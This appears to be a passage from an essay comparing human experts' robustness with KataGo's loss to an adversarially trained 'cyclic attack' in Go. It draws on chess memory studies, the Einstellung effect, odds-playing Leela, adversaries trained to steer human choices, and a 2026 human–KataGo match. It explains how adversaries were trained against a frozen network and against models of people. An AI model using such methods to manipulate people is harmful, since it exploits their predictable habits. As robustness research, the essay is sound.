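| Average pieces per chunk | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

On the random positions, the master did no better than the beginner, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones. So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar clusters of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each cluster as one item.

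The researchers counted pieces that a player placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk, and took a longer pause to mark the start of the next. To check this rule, they had the players copy positions that stayed in view, and treated the pieces placed after each glance as a chunk. In both tasks, pieces within a chunk tended to stand next to each other, defend each other, or share a colour and type, while pieces on either side of a pause were related little more often than chance would predict. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, the usual formation around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

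The master recalled more chunks as well as bigger ones, which did not fit the idea that everyone can hold about the same number of items in mind. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon later proposed that a master's most familiar chunks grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares in a well-known opening, and slots for details that vary, such as where a bishop has gone. Filling a slot is quick, so a master can take in a large part of the board at once.

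### Why patterns alone predict fragility

Several details suggest that this kind of knowledge works badly in unfamiliar positions. Chase and Simon's master complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and had trouble with positions taken from the middle of an exchange. The master's score rose from 62% to 81% on nine calmer positions from master games. Masters also recall mirrored positions less well, which suggests that they store each chunk together with its place on the board. KataGo's convolutional layers run the same calculation at every point on the board, so a master's chunks may be more tied to location than the network's features.

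Experts keep a small advantage even with random positions, though it can seem to disappear altogether. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 analysis in which Gobet and Simon combined many such experiments and found this advantage. Experts apparently recognise the few meaningful clusters that turn up by chance, so they are still relying on pattern recognition.

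However, these experiments tested memory. Chase and Simon didn't ask their players to choose a move in a random position or say who was winning. In a real game the board stays in view, so a master who can't memorise a strange position in five seconds may still be able to work out what to do in it.

### Stones that belong to several groups

In *Skilled perception in Go* (1976), Judith Reitman tried the chunking method on one Go master and one beginner. It worked less well than in chess. No single pause length divided either player's recall into consistent chunks. *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, by Burmeister, Saito and colleagues, reports that Reitman found that chunks in Go form overlapping clusters rather than a simple hierarchy, in which each stone would belong to one cluster and each cluster to a larger one.

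Overlap suits Go because a stone often serves more than one purpose. In the cyclic attack, a player who thinks of the ring only as a wall around a dead group, and not also as a surrounded group, has less reason to check its liberties and may miss the danger. Reitman's work makes it plausible that strong players see the ring both ways, but Reitman did not test anyone on rings.

The evidence is also weak. Reitman timed players' pauses and had them circle the stones that belonged together. McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues later pointed out in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* (1981) that pauses vary too much from one attempt to the next, and that circling works only if people can report their own thinking accurately.

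The researchers therefore developed another method to study programmers. Each of 22 people learned 21 words from a programming language and recalled them 25 times, and the researchers looked for words that always appeared together. Experts grouped the words by what they do in a program. Some beginners grouped them by first letter or length, or strung them into phrases such as "true is real then false". Expert chunks can therefore depend on function as well as appearance, and a chunk based on function might still work after a change in appearance that would make one based on shape fail.

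Strong Go players also seem to remember moves by their purpose. Burmeister and colleagues showed three leading amateurs the opening moves of professional games, as fast as one every half second. The players then replayed them with very few mistakes. One described making up a story as the moves appeared, and said the few moves that didn't fit the story stood out and were easier to remember. Another remembered what the professionals had been thinking.

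A player who expects moves to make sense will notice when an odd opponent's move doesn't, but KataGo's search has no such check. Noticing a strange move only helps if the player then works out what it threatens, and surprise can also interfere with memory. In this experiment, one unexpected move led the first player to misremember the move before it. The moves were sensible ones from professional games, so the study can't show how the players would have reacted to nonsensical ones.

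### How an amateur can judge a ring

Go players have a way to check a group that doesn't depend on having seen one like it before. The capture rule is the same for every shape, and it leads directly to a procedure for counting:

1. Start at any stone in the group and move from each stone to the neighbouring stones of the same colour, skipping stones already visited.
2. At each stone, look at the empty points next to it and count only those not counted before.
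3. Stop when there are no unvisited stones left.

In mathematical terms, if N(s) is the set of empty points next to stone s, a group of stones s₁ to sₙ has

liberties = | N(s₁) ∪ N(s₂) ∪ … ∪ N(sₙ) |

The symbol ∪ merges the sets, so a point that appears in several of them counts once, and the bars give the number of points in the result.

The procedure works for any shape. It always ends, because a group has a limited number of stones and the player visits each only once. It also can't miss a stone, because any path of connected stones from the starting point to a missed stone would include a visited stone next to an unvisited one, and the player checks all the neighbours of every visited stone. A ring is no harder than a line, because the count stops when it comes back to the first stone. If Wu is right about the network, its count keeps going round the ring.

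The player also counts the liberties of the stones inside the ring to see whether the ring is in danger. Suppose the ring of 24 black stones from the earlier illustration has 4 of its 5 liberties outside and 1 inside. The white group inside has 2 liberties, one shared with the ring and one in its only eye, and the white stones outside are safe.

Black needs two moves to capture the inner group, first at the shared point and then in the eye. The first move also fills one of the ring's own liberties. White needs five moves to capture the ring and must play the shared point last, because playing there sooner would leave the inner group with only its eye, which Black could then fill.

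If White fills one outside liberty, Black can safely play elsewhere. If White fills a second, Black has to respond. Black takes the shared point, White fills a third outside liberty, and Black plays in the eye and captures the inner group with one liberty to spare. But if Black ignores the second move as well, White fills a third liberty, leaving just one outside. Black is now too late, because after Black takes the shared point, White captures the ring by filling its last liberty.

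The player has to get two small numbers right and understand how the shared point and the eye affect them.

Counting also means that a player doesn't have to imagine every move up to the capture, because the two totals show roughly who will win the race. More complicated fights still require working through some actual moves, and players can miscount.

KataGo's software applies the capture rule exactly whenever it removes stones from the board, but it relies on its network to judge who is winning. A person can use the rule for that judgment too.

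It is less certain how reliably amateurs do this. Pelrine's comments on the games and the estimate by Tseng and colleagues that amateurs would defend almost every time are opinions from people who know Go and the attack. The experiments on the cyclic attack didn't test whether a group of amateurs would count when faced with rings.

### Better players look further ahead, and overlook less

De Groot's results suggest that search has little to do with skill, but more recent work finds that it matters, at least while people are improving. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players each try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, which leaves plenty of room for planning, but it is simple enough that researchers can model each player's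 choices.

Their model scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as pieces already in line. It builds a tree of possible moves, starting with the most promising ones and dropping those that look poor. To reproduce human mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and sometimes leaves out a feature, as if the player had not noticed it. The researchers fitted this model to each person's moves and measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the tree.

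Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' weighting of the features became slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points, and the rest of the gain had no clear source.

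A group of 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on their phones showed the same improvements in planning and attention. The weights also improved in this group, perhaps because they had started out worse. So practice can improve pattern knowledge and search together. Better players in this game were also better at remembering board features.

*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, presents it as a contribution to the old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The study's results don't necessarily conflict with de Groot's, because he compared masters with weaker but experienced players, while the study's players were new to the game. People may learn to search further early on and then gain more from knowing which moves to search.

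Deeper planning could help make people robust, but the model fits people best with a depth of only 4 to 6 moves, and van Opheusden and colleagues caution that the later moves in such a plan are probably vague. In Go, a plan that short would often end before the capture that completes a cyclic attack. The improvement in attention may matter more, because a player who never looks at the ring won't count its liberties. Neither possibility has been tested directly, since the computer opponents in the study were not trained to exploit particular players.

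In an experiment that limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned deeper but did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning.

People seem able to adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in puzzles that required looking one to eight steps ahead. The planning model that best matched their first attempts generally had the minimum depth the puzzle needed. This ability would help against a strange opponent only if the player could tell that the position needed more thought. Nobody was trying to hide the difficulty of the puzzles, whereas the cyclic attack works because the ring looks safe.

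### Judging a game nobody has played before

People can also form a reasonable opinion of a game they have never played, without any patterns from that game to rely on. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested more than 1,000 people on 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. Most were variations on tic-tac-toe that changed the board, the number of moves per turn or the way to win. In one, a player who got three in a row lost.

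In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely each side was to win. The researchers explained their answers with a model that simulates about six games and then gives an estimate. The model looks one step ahead and scores each possible move by how much it would help its own side towards the goal and how much it would block the opponent. It chooses with some randomness but is more likely to choose moves that do well on both counts.

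This model explained 81% of the variation in people's average estimates from game to game. The researchers thought noise in the data would limit any model to 82%. A model with deeper search, similar to the one for experienced four-in-a-row players, explained 65%, and one that moved at random explained 47%. People's estimates were also fairly good. In the 78 games where the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variation in people's estimates.

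A person can therefore base a first judgement on the rules and the goal, whereas the judgement of KataGo's value network is based only on its training games. The human judgement is shallow, though it is enough to play sensibly on a first attempt. Collins and colleagues matched beginners with other beginners, and a crafty opponent could presumably beat someone who looks only one move ahead.

Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built a program on a similar idea for video games. It assumes from the start that a game contains objects of different kinds and that rules govern what happens when they meet. It then considers possible sets of rules and updates its belief in each one according to Bayes' theorem:

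P(rules | observations) ∝ P(observations | rules) × P(rules)

The last term measures how plausible the rules seemed beforehand, and the term before it measures how well they predict what the program has seen. The program explores to resolve uncertainty and plans by simulating what would happen under the most likely rules. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as quickly as people did, in minutes of play, and handled new levels well. A program that has learned that touching a certain kind of object is fatal can apply that rule wherever such an object appears. But handling new levels is an easier test than facing an opponent trained to find mistakes in the learned rules.

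Much of the human advantage seems to come from knowledge people bring to a game. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) by changing the graphics of a simple game with ladders, keys and enemies. They left the underlying game alone but hid cues people normally rely on, such as an object's familiar appearance or the resemblance between things that behave alike. People finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than 20 once enough of these cues were gone.

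This limits the robustness people showed in the Atari experiments described earlier, because most of what they knew about objects still applied after those games were changed. When a game stops following familiar regularities, people learn slowly too.

### Knowing why a method works

In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately but have trouble when conditions change. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can alter them or invent new ones.

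In Go, a routine expert could follow the rule "Don't waste moves capturing dead stones" for years without trouble, because it is good advice in nearly every game. A player who knows why the rule usually works also knows when to break it, and saving the ring requires breaking it. By this standard, KataGo resembles a very strong routine expert.

Strong human players are not necessarily adaptive ones. Years of practice against ordinary opponents reward fast, routine play, and a player who has always won capturing races by feel may have stopped counting liberties carefully. Hatano and Inagaki distinguish two outcomes of practice, but their distinction doesn't show which one a particular Go player has reached.

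Researchers could help test whether experts rely on checking by showing strong Go players a mixture of ringed and ordinary groups, too briefly to count liberties, and asking which groups are in danger. They would then have the players judge similar positions with plenty of time. If the players' first impressions of rings were poor but their judgments improved when they could count, their robustness would depend on checking. If their first impressions were already good, they would have learned better patterns than KataGo did, even though large rings are rare in human games too.

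## When human experts lose to the unfamiliar

Experts can fail to get past a first impression even when they have unlimited time to check it. Chess provides the best measurements of this because players have reliable ratings and researchers can build positions with a single best move.

### A well-known checkmate that hides a quicker one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins had people solve five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same long method. Both that method and a shorter one worked on the next two puzzles, but more than 80% of people kept using the long one. When they got a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't had the earlier practice. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. It appeared after only five practice puzzles, far fewer than the thousands a chess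 master has solved.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested 34 strong chess players for the effect. In the first position, White can win in five moves with the smothered mate, a famous trick in which White gives up the queen to make a black piece block its own king's escape. White also has a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw a nearly identical position, with one black bishop on a different square so that only the three-move win worked. The researchers also gave this second position to 24 weaker players.

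| Skill level | Found the three-move win when both worked | Found it when only that win worked |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | not tested |
| International master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

Every expert who missed the short win found it once the familiar win, a smothered mate, was removed, so they did not lack the knowledge. With the smothered mate available, they performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker performed without it. That gap is about 600 rating points, and a player with that advantage would normally expect to score about 97% against the weaker player.

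All the experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds, but the grandmasters who succeeded needed only seven, so lack of effort does not explain the failures. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), tracked players' eyes. Players who said they were looking for a better solution kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the one they had already found.

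The strongest players resist the effect, though not completely. The 100% in the table is uncertain because only six grandmasters took part, and the curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to all the results gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding the short win. In a second experiment, players only had to find the best move in four easier positions, where the better solution differed from the familiar one from the first move. Grandmasters and international masters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. A third experiment tested 12 specialists in one opening on a position where a familiar detail seemed to rule out the right plan. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, but none of the other seven players did.

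The researchers also asked 12 other experts to predict the results of the first experiment. They expected 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters to find the short win, but only 18% and 0% did. One of them said no master would miss it. This is a reason to be cautious about the estimate by Tseng and colleagues that amateurs would defend against the cyclic attack virtually every time. That estimate is also an opinion about what other people would find easy in a position where a familiar rule is misleading.

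However, fixation did these players very little harm, whereas KataGo's mistake loses the game. The smothered mate also wins, just two moves later, and in the second experiment the familiar move still gave a clear advantage. When later researchers made the familiar move a blunder, all of the expert players avoided it.

### Outside one's own openings

Chess players specialise in particular openings, so researchers can give them unfamiliar positions without changing the game. The same three psychologists did this in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009). They compared experts of similar overall strength who played different openings, asking each to recall positions and solve problems from their own openings and from others.

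Players working in their own openings performed like players about one standard deviation stronger. They also considered fewer moves and looked further ahead than they did in unfamiliar positions.

One standard deviation is about 200 rating points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%, so a master whose opponent chooses the opening well may have serious trouble. But a master playing 200 points worse is still far better than an amateur. The drop in performance is also gradual, whereas altering a single stone of a ring could greatly change KataGo's judgement of who was winning.

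The wider search is a sensible response to not knowing what to do, and KataGo's search largely lacks it. But it depends on players recognising that the position is unfamiliar. That is easy when the opening is strange, but in the smothered-mate position everything looked familiar.

### Changing the rules of bridge

In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. The experts were hurt more than the novices by changes to the game's deeper structure, but less by changes that affected only how it looked. *Expertise as mental set*, by the psychologist Jennifer Wiley, describes the deeper change as a new bidding procedure. Sternberg has also described a rule under which whoever played the lowest card in one round led the next.

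Experts had more habits to lose, so it isn't surprising that the altered rules hurt their play more than the novices'. They still outplayed the novices in the altered game. Bilalić and colleagues also object that altering the rules creates a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. That objection seems right for the question here, because KataGo had trained on both the game it lost and the rules it lost under.

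Similar studies of other jobs have the same problem to different degrees. One found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass, but serving drinks doesn't require that judgment, and a better-controlled replication found the opposite. A tax study is harder to dismiss because applying new tax laws is part of an accountant's job. Wiley reports that expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply a new law correctly after reading about it, because the law disallowed some standard deductions.

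### Left-handers and softball pitchers

About one person in ten is left-handed, but left-handers are much more common among the best players in some fast sports. Florian Loffing compared the share of left-handers in the elite rankings of several ball games in *Left-handedness and time pressure in elite interactive ball games* (2017). It was about 9% in the sport that gave players the most time to react and about 30% in the one that gave them the least.

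The usual explanation is that left-handers are rare. Players have to start moving before the ball's path is clear, so they learn to read the opponent's body, mostly by facing right-handers. In a 2009 experiment by Norbert Hagemann, tennis players predicted the direction of right-handers' strokes better than that of left-handers'. Jörg Schorer, Loffing and colleagues later found that people who practised on left-handed handball throws got better at predicting them. This supports the rarity explanation and suggests that ordinary practice can correct the weakness.

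Left-handers generally aren't unusually common in sports like darts, where nobody has to read an opponent. This counts against the rival explanation that they have some inborn advantage in speed or spatial skill. Some of the difference comes from the sports themselves. In baseball, managers like to use left-handed pitchers against left-handed batters, which creates jobs for left-handers whether or not their throws are hard to read. The 30% figure for baseball pitchers therefore probably overstates the effect of rarity.

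Whatever the mix, left-handers' advantage is modest. They reach high rankings a little more often than they otherwise would, but right-handed professionals regularly beat left-handed ones, and no professional loses to a left-handed beginner.

In a more dramatic example, the softball pitcher Jennie Finch struck out Albert Pujols, one of the best hitters in baseball, at an exhibition in 2004. David Epstein explains it in much the same way in *The Sports Gene* (2013). A softball pitcher throws underarm, from about 43 feet instead of 60. The ball is slower but takes about as long to arrive, and the batter can't use the cues learned from years of facing overarm pitching.

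This is closer to the Go attack than anything else in sport, because Finch would presumably have pitched badly in professional baseball. But it is an anecdote. Even against ordinary pitching, the best hitters fail more often than they succeed, so a few strikeouts are weak evidence, and nobody seems to have measured how fast such hitters would improve over a week of practice. The ball, the distance and the throw also differ from baseball's, so this is partly a change of game, like the altered bridge.

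### Chess programs tuned to beat people

Since 2024, volunteers have been building versions of the chess program Leela Chess Zero to beat strong humans at odds, meaning that Leela starts the game without one of its pieces. A grandmaster with an extra knight has a position that should be easily winning, so Leela can win only if the grandmaster makes mistakes.

The first version used an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. The next version had its own network, trained on games between the first version and an engine that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). This method resembles the training of the cyclic adversary, with a model of human players in place of the victim.

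*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports two matches at knight odds against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. David Navara beat the first version of Leela, with six wins, two losses and two draws. Awonder Liang lost to the new version, with one win, six losses and seven draws. The special training seems to have helped a great deal, though the evidence is only two players and a few games.

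Later results are more lopsided. Except in the last row, the games in the table were played at blitz speed, typically three minutes per player plus two seconds per move.

| Odds and opponent | Leela won | Drawn | Human won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, Navara (ordinary network) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Knight, Liang (odds network) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Knight, Hikaru Nakamura | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Rook, Nakamura | 7 | 5 | 2 |
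| Rook, grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook, players averaging 2166, 90 minutes each | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, did better than his peers. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on computers at home, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that other players in the top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games at knight odds, without a win. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the extra rook to help more than it did.

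Part of the method is to limit how deeply Leela searches. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman (2025) explains that a deeper search finds the refutation of every trick, rates all moves as equally hopeless and picks the one that would last longest against a perfect opponent. The team therefore tested different limits against engines that imitate grandmasters, and settled on 20,000 positions per move for knight odds (later raised to 30,000) and 800 for queen odds. So these programs play objectively worse moves because people are more likely to answer them badly. The cyclic adversary also gained nothing from long searches.

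A critic in the same discussion argued that the program should instead estimate how likely each human reply is and search accordingly. The cyclic adversary does roughly this with KataGo's replies. Kaufman agreed that estimating the likelihood of human replies would be better but said nobody had yet made it work for odds games.

### What more time changes

At blitz speed, a human can't check much. The best test of this is a match played by Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who had already faced the knight-odds program many times with ten minutes per game plus three seconds per move. He won one of those games, drew 14 and lost 62, according to an earlier post in the same thread (Kaufman, 2025). In January 2025, Benjamin played an eight-game match with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, about seven times as long. Kaufman reported that with one game left, Benjamin led by four points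 to three and could no longer lose the match.

Benjamin had turned down an even slower match because he thought playing with an extra knight mostly meant not overlooking anything. That fits the idea that careful checking protects people. Extra search helped KataGo much less against the cyclic adversary.

Time helps less when the players are weaker. The last row of the table comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), where players from strong amateurs to international masters had 90 minutes and an extra rook. They won five of 31 games, and every winner played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by a stronger engine. Few of the losses came from obvious blunders. Most came from mistakes deep in complicated positions, of a kind that masters can usually spot with enough time. The human-robust standard does not cover these mistakes, since a person of ordinary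 skill would make them too.

People learn to play these programs, but slowly. In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong succeeded, with a total score of 20 to 14. Xiong had a losing record on the first day and said that earlier practice against the queen-odds program had helped. A weaker player who writes as ArnieChipmunk needed almost 100 attempts to beat the rook-odds program. The programs also change, because Kaufman regularly removes openings that have gone badly.

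These results show that an opponent trained on a model of human play can exploit human mistakes better than an equally strong one that assumes good replies. But they aren't a human version of the cyclic attack, since nobody has built a chess program that beats grandmasters and loses to amateurs. Leela doesn't need a special trick to beat grandmasters because it is far stronger than they are, and the odds only narrow that gap.

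### An adversary trained on human choices

Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained adversaries against people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), though on much simpler tasks than chess. They first recorded how people behaved in a task and trained a neural network to predict each next choice. Then they trained an adversary against that network, which, unlike a person, could play as many rounds as necessary. Finally, they used the adversary on new participants. The network tracked each person's choices and gave the adversary a running estimate of what the person would do next.

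In the first task, people chose between two options 100 times and sometimes received a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which options would give a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one target option, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so neither was better overall. People still chose the target option about 70% of the time.

The adversary did this largely through timing. To steer a person toward the left-hand option, for example, it can place rewards there when the person is likely to choose left, which builds a habit. Once the person is choosing left nearly every time, the adversary can use up the right-hand rewards on rounds when they will go uncollected. Both options carry the same total reward, but the person misses most of what was on the right.

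In the second task, people had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another. The adversary arranged the order of the shapes, which raised the number of errors by about a quarter. In the third, people decided how much money to invest with a partner, played by the adversary. The amount tripled, and the partner chose how much to return. The adversary learned to earn more than a partner that returned random amounts. When the researchers changed its goal, it learned to even out the two players' earnings.

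This is the best direct evidence that researchers can build an opponent to exploit people in general, and they did it without playing a million games against a human victim. However, the participants weren't experts and had no reason to suspect an adversary. They also had no rule for checking their choice between two buttons, whereas a Go player can count liberties. Anyone who knew the adversary's method could alternate between the buttons and end up at 50%.

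### Which of these failures resemble KataGo's

KataGo's failure is striking because the program loses nearly every game to an opponent that a beginner can beat, and it repeats the same mistake in the next game.

| Case | Size of the loss | Recovery | Could a much weaker player cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo and the cyclic attack | Nearly every game | Only through new training | Yes |
| Familiar checkmate in chess | A better move, seldom the game | At once, when the familiar move stops working | Not tested |
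| Unfamiliar openings | About one standard deviation of skill | Not measured | Unlikely |
| Altered bridge | More than novices lost, but experts stayed ahead | Not measured | No, it took a rule change |
| Left-handed opponents | A modest disadvantage | Improves with practice | No |
| Softball pitching (anecdote) | A few strikeouts | Not measured | Perhaps, in a different game |
| Odds-playing Leela in blitz | Most games, despite an extra piece | Slow, but extra time helps at once | No |
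| Adversary trained on choices | Choices shift from an even split to about 70% | Not measured | Yes, it needs no skill at the task |

Dezfouli and colleagues refute the broadest version of the premise, that nobody could build an opponent to exploit people the way researchers exploited KataGo. People have predictable habits, which a network can learn from records and an adversary can use. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how skilled people would fare at what they are skilled in.

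The chess experiments refute a different version of the premise, that experts reliably find the right move if they have the knowledge and the time, because most masters did not find it. But the masters stopped failing as soon as the familiar idea no longer worked, whereas KataGo kept leaving its rings undefended while they were being captured. Fixation therefore only qualifies the premise as people usually mean it, that a master won't repeatedly lose to somebody far weaker. Specialised openings and left-handers also only qualify it, because experts keep most of their advantage against them.

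Whether the odds games show that human experts lack robustness depends on what robustness means. If it means keeping a winning position against an opponent who has studied your mistakes, then the best blitz players in the world are not robust, and Nakamura's 13 losses in 16 games are about as bad as any result in the Atari experiments. If it means not losing to a bad player, the odds games are not evidence against people, because Leela is never a bad player. Someone could settle the question by training a chess program against a model of human play until it beat masters, while limiting it so severely that ordinary club players could still beat it.

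## Why people and programs have not been given the same test

Researchers searched for KataGo's weaknesses in a way that nobody has searched for a person's. They had a copy of the program that never learned from a defeat, and they could check which move it would play in any position as often as they liked. Human experts may therefore seem more robust than programs partly because their weaknesses have not been searched for as thoroughly.

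### A million games against an opponent that never changes

Wang and colleagues report in an appendix that they trained the cyclic adversary on about 1,010,000 games and the simpler passing adversary on 91,800. A professional who played two serious games a week for 50 years would play 5,200. By that rough estimate, the cyclic adversary trained on nearly 200 careers' worth of games and the passing adversary on about 18.

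The adversary also learned how KataGo would play in positions that never came up. It ran 600 visits before each move, during which it looked up the move probabilities that KataGo's network gave in imagined positions. If it did this only 100 times per move, and made 100 moves per game, it collected about 10 billion sets of move probabilities over its training. A professional preparing for a match can study the opponent's past games, but can't find out how the opponent would play in billions of imagined positions.

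KataGo's developers publish networks from its entire training history, so the adversary could start against a very weak one and then train against stronger ones. Someone preparing to play a human professional can't do this, because they can only practise against the professional at their current strength.

Training the adversary would have taken a single graphics processor about six years, though an attacker could manage with less computing. After a third of the full training, the adversary was winning 65% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. But playing even a hundredth of the training games against a person would fill two human careers, and for the test to be the same, the person would have to learn nothing throughout.

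In the discussion where Wu explained the loop error, one commenter imagined querying a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a trick that beat him. The commenter thought it was borderline whether the win would be your own. Another replied that they would certainly study Carlsen's games with a computer and play any refutation it found, though Carlsen might have an answer ready. Chess professionals do prepare this way, but they have only a limited number of finished games to study, and their opponents expect the preparation.

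### What the attack proves once somebody has found it

The flaw in KataGo is real even though it took a million games to find, and people can now exploit it without repeating that search. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from game records and won with it by hand, even against programs whose networks he had not queried. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack developed on a public program could then be used on a private one. The attack also relies on KataGo making a mistake that beginners usually avoid.

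Some failures can be found without playing a million games. The researchers built a position by hand in which Black's stones form several separate columns next to a large white group. Black wins by following a simple rule, which is to connect two columns immediately if White plays between them, and otherwise to connect any two that are still apart. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time, apparently because one lapse in a long series of moves is enough to lose. An opponent could hardly use the position, though, because it looks nothing like a real game. Psychologists have also built positions by hand that mislead chess masters, such as the one with the smothered mate.

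All this shows that KataGo has a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that people lack one. That depends on how likely a human weakness would be to come to light without a similar search. Let p be the probability, before we look at any evidence, that strong players share a weakness of this kind. Let d be the probability that ordinary play would have exposed it by now if it existed. If ordinary play has exposed nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

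P(weakness | none exposed) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 0.5. If d is 0.9, the probability of a hidden weakness falls to about 9%. If d is 0.1, it falls only to 47%, so the clean record is almost no evidence against one. d could be low, since three years of heavy use did not expose KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack. On the other hand, people have been trying to beat each other at Go for far longer.

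Judging KataGo by the mistakes that beginners avoid is also somewhat unfair, because it makes people the standard. Professionals regularly make mistakes that KataGo would avoid without any search, and nobody finds this alarming because other professionals make them too. A more neutral test is whether a player loses to an opponent who is weak against almost everyone else. KataGo fails this test too, but nobody has given strong human players the same test with an opponent trained to beat them.

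### Learning from the first defeat

KataGo used the same network in all 1,000 of the main test games and lost 973 of them. Suppose a person lost the first three games to a trick, then worked it out and never fell for it again. Over 1,000 games, that person would lose 0.3% to the trick, compared with KataGo's 97%, even though both would have lost the first game.

A win rate over many games depends on whether a player falls for a new trick and how long the player keeps falling for it. KataGo does badly on both. We have some evidence that people learn, but very little about how they would do in their first game against an adversary trained to beat them.

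The novice who beat the cyclic adversary doesn't fill this gap, because the novice had helped to create it and knew what it would try. People who played it on the public server could also play it repeatedly and adjust. Wang and colleagues mention the same imbalance in the online ratings of Go programs, where people can change their strategy between games while the program stays the same, which in a sense lets them attack it. In the discussion with Wu, one of the researchers added that an older way to exploit a program was to find a game it had lost and replay the key moves.

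Whether it is fair to test a frozen program depends on what we want to know. We learn little more about how well KataGo's network judges groups from hundreds of defeats by the same trick than from the first few. But its failure to learn matters a great deal if we want to know whether we can rely on KataGo, because most people use a network that stays fixed until its developers release a new one. KataGo does not adjust to an opponent during play, though researchers have built agents that do.

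A changing opponent is also harder to attack. As the passing adversary specialised in beating the June 2022 network, its win rate against an older KataGo network fell to around 22%. A professional who keeps studying changes too, so an attack trained on last year's games might no longer work.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026 and changed his approach after losing the first. He had a two-stone handicap, so he began each game with two black stones on the board, an advantage worth roughly 17 or 18 points. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

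Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The newspaper's report on the final game, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026), describes the first game as a crushing defeat in which KataGo surprised Shin with an early move.

Two days later, Shin won by 4.5 points with a more cautious plan. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), he chose the Flying Dagger, an opening with long, complicated sequences that settle a large part of the board early. This left KataGo less room to make up the handicap. Shin said afterwards that the opening had gone to plan, but that at one point in the middle game he thought he would lose.

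For the third game, Shin planned to avoid fights and hold secure territory, and he won by 11.5 points. KataGo had previously dominated professionals at the same handicap, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

Shin tried to keep the fighting to a minimum and won by playing well from a head start. He did not use the cyclic attack, so the match is no evidence about how KataGo now handles loops.

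The results alone are also weak evidence that Shin adapted, because a player who loses one game out of three will lose the first one a third of the time by chance. The better evidence is that he chose a different plan after the defeat and could explain why. KataGo also opened the third game differently from the first two, but a program can vary its openings without learning from earlier games.

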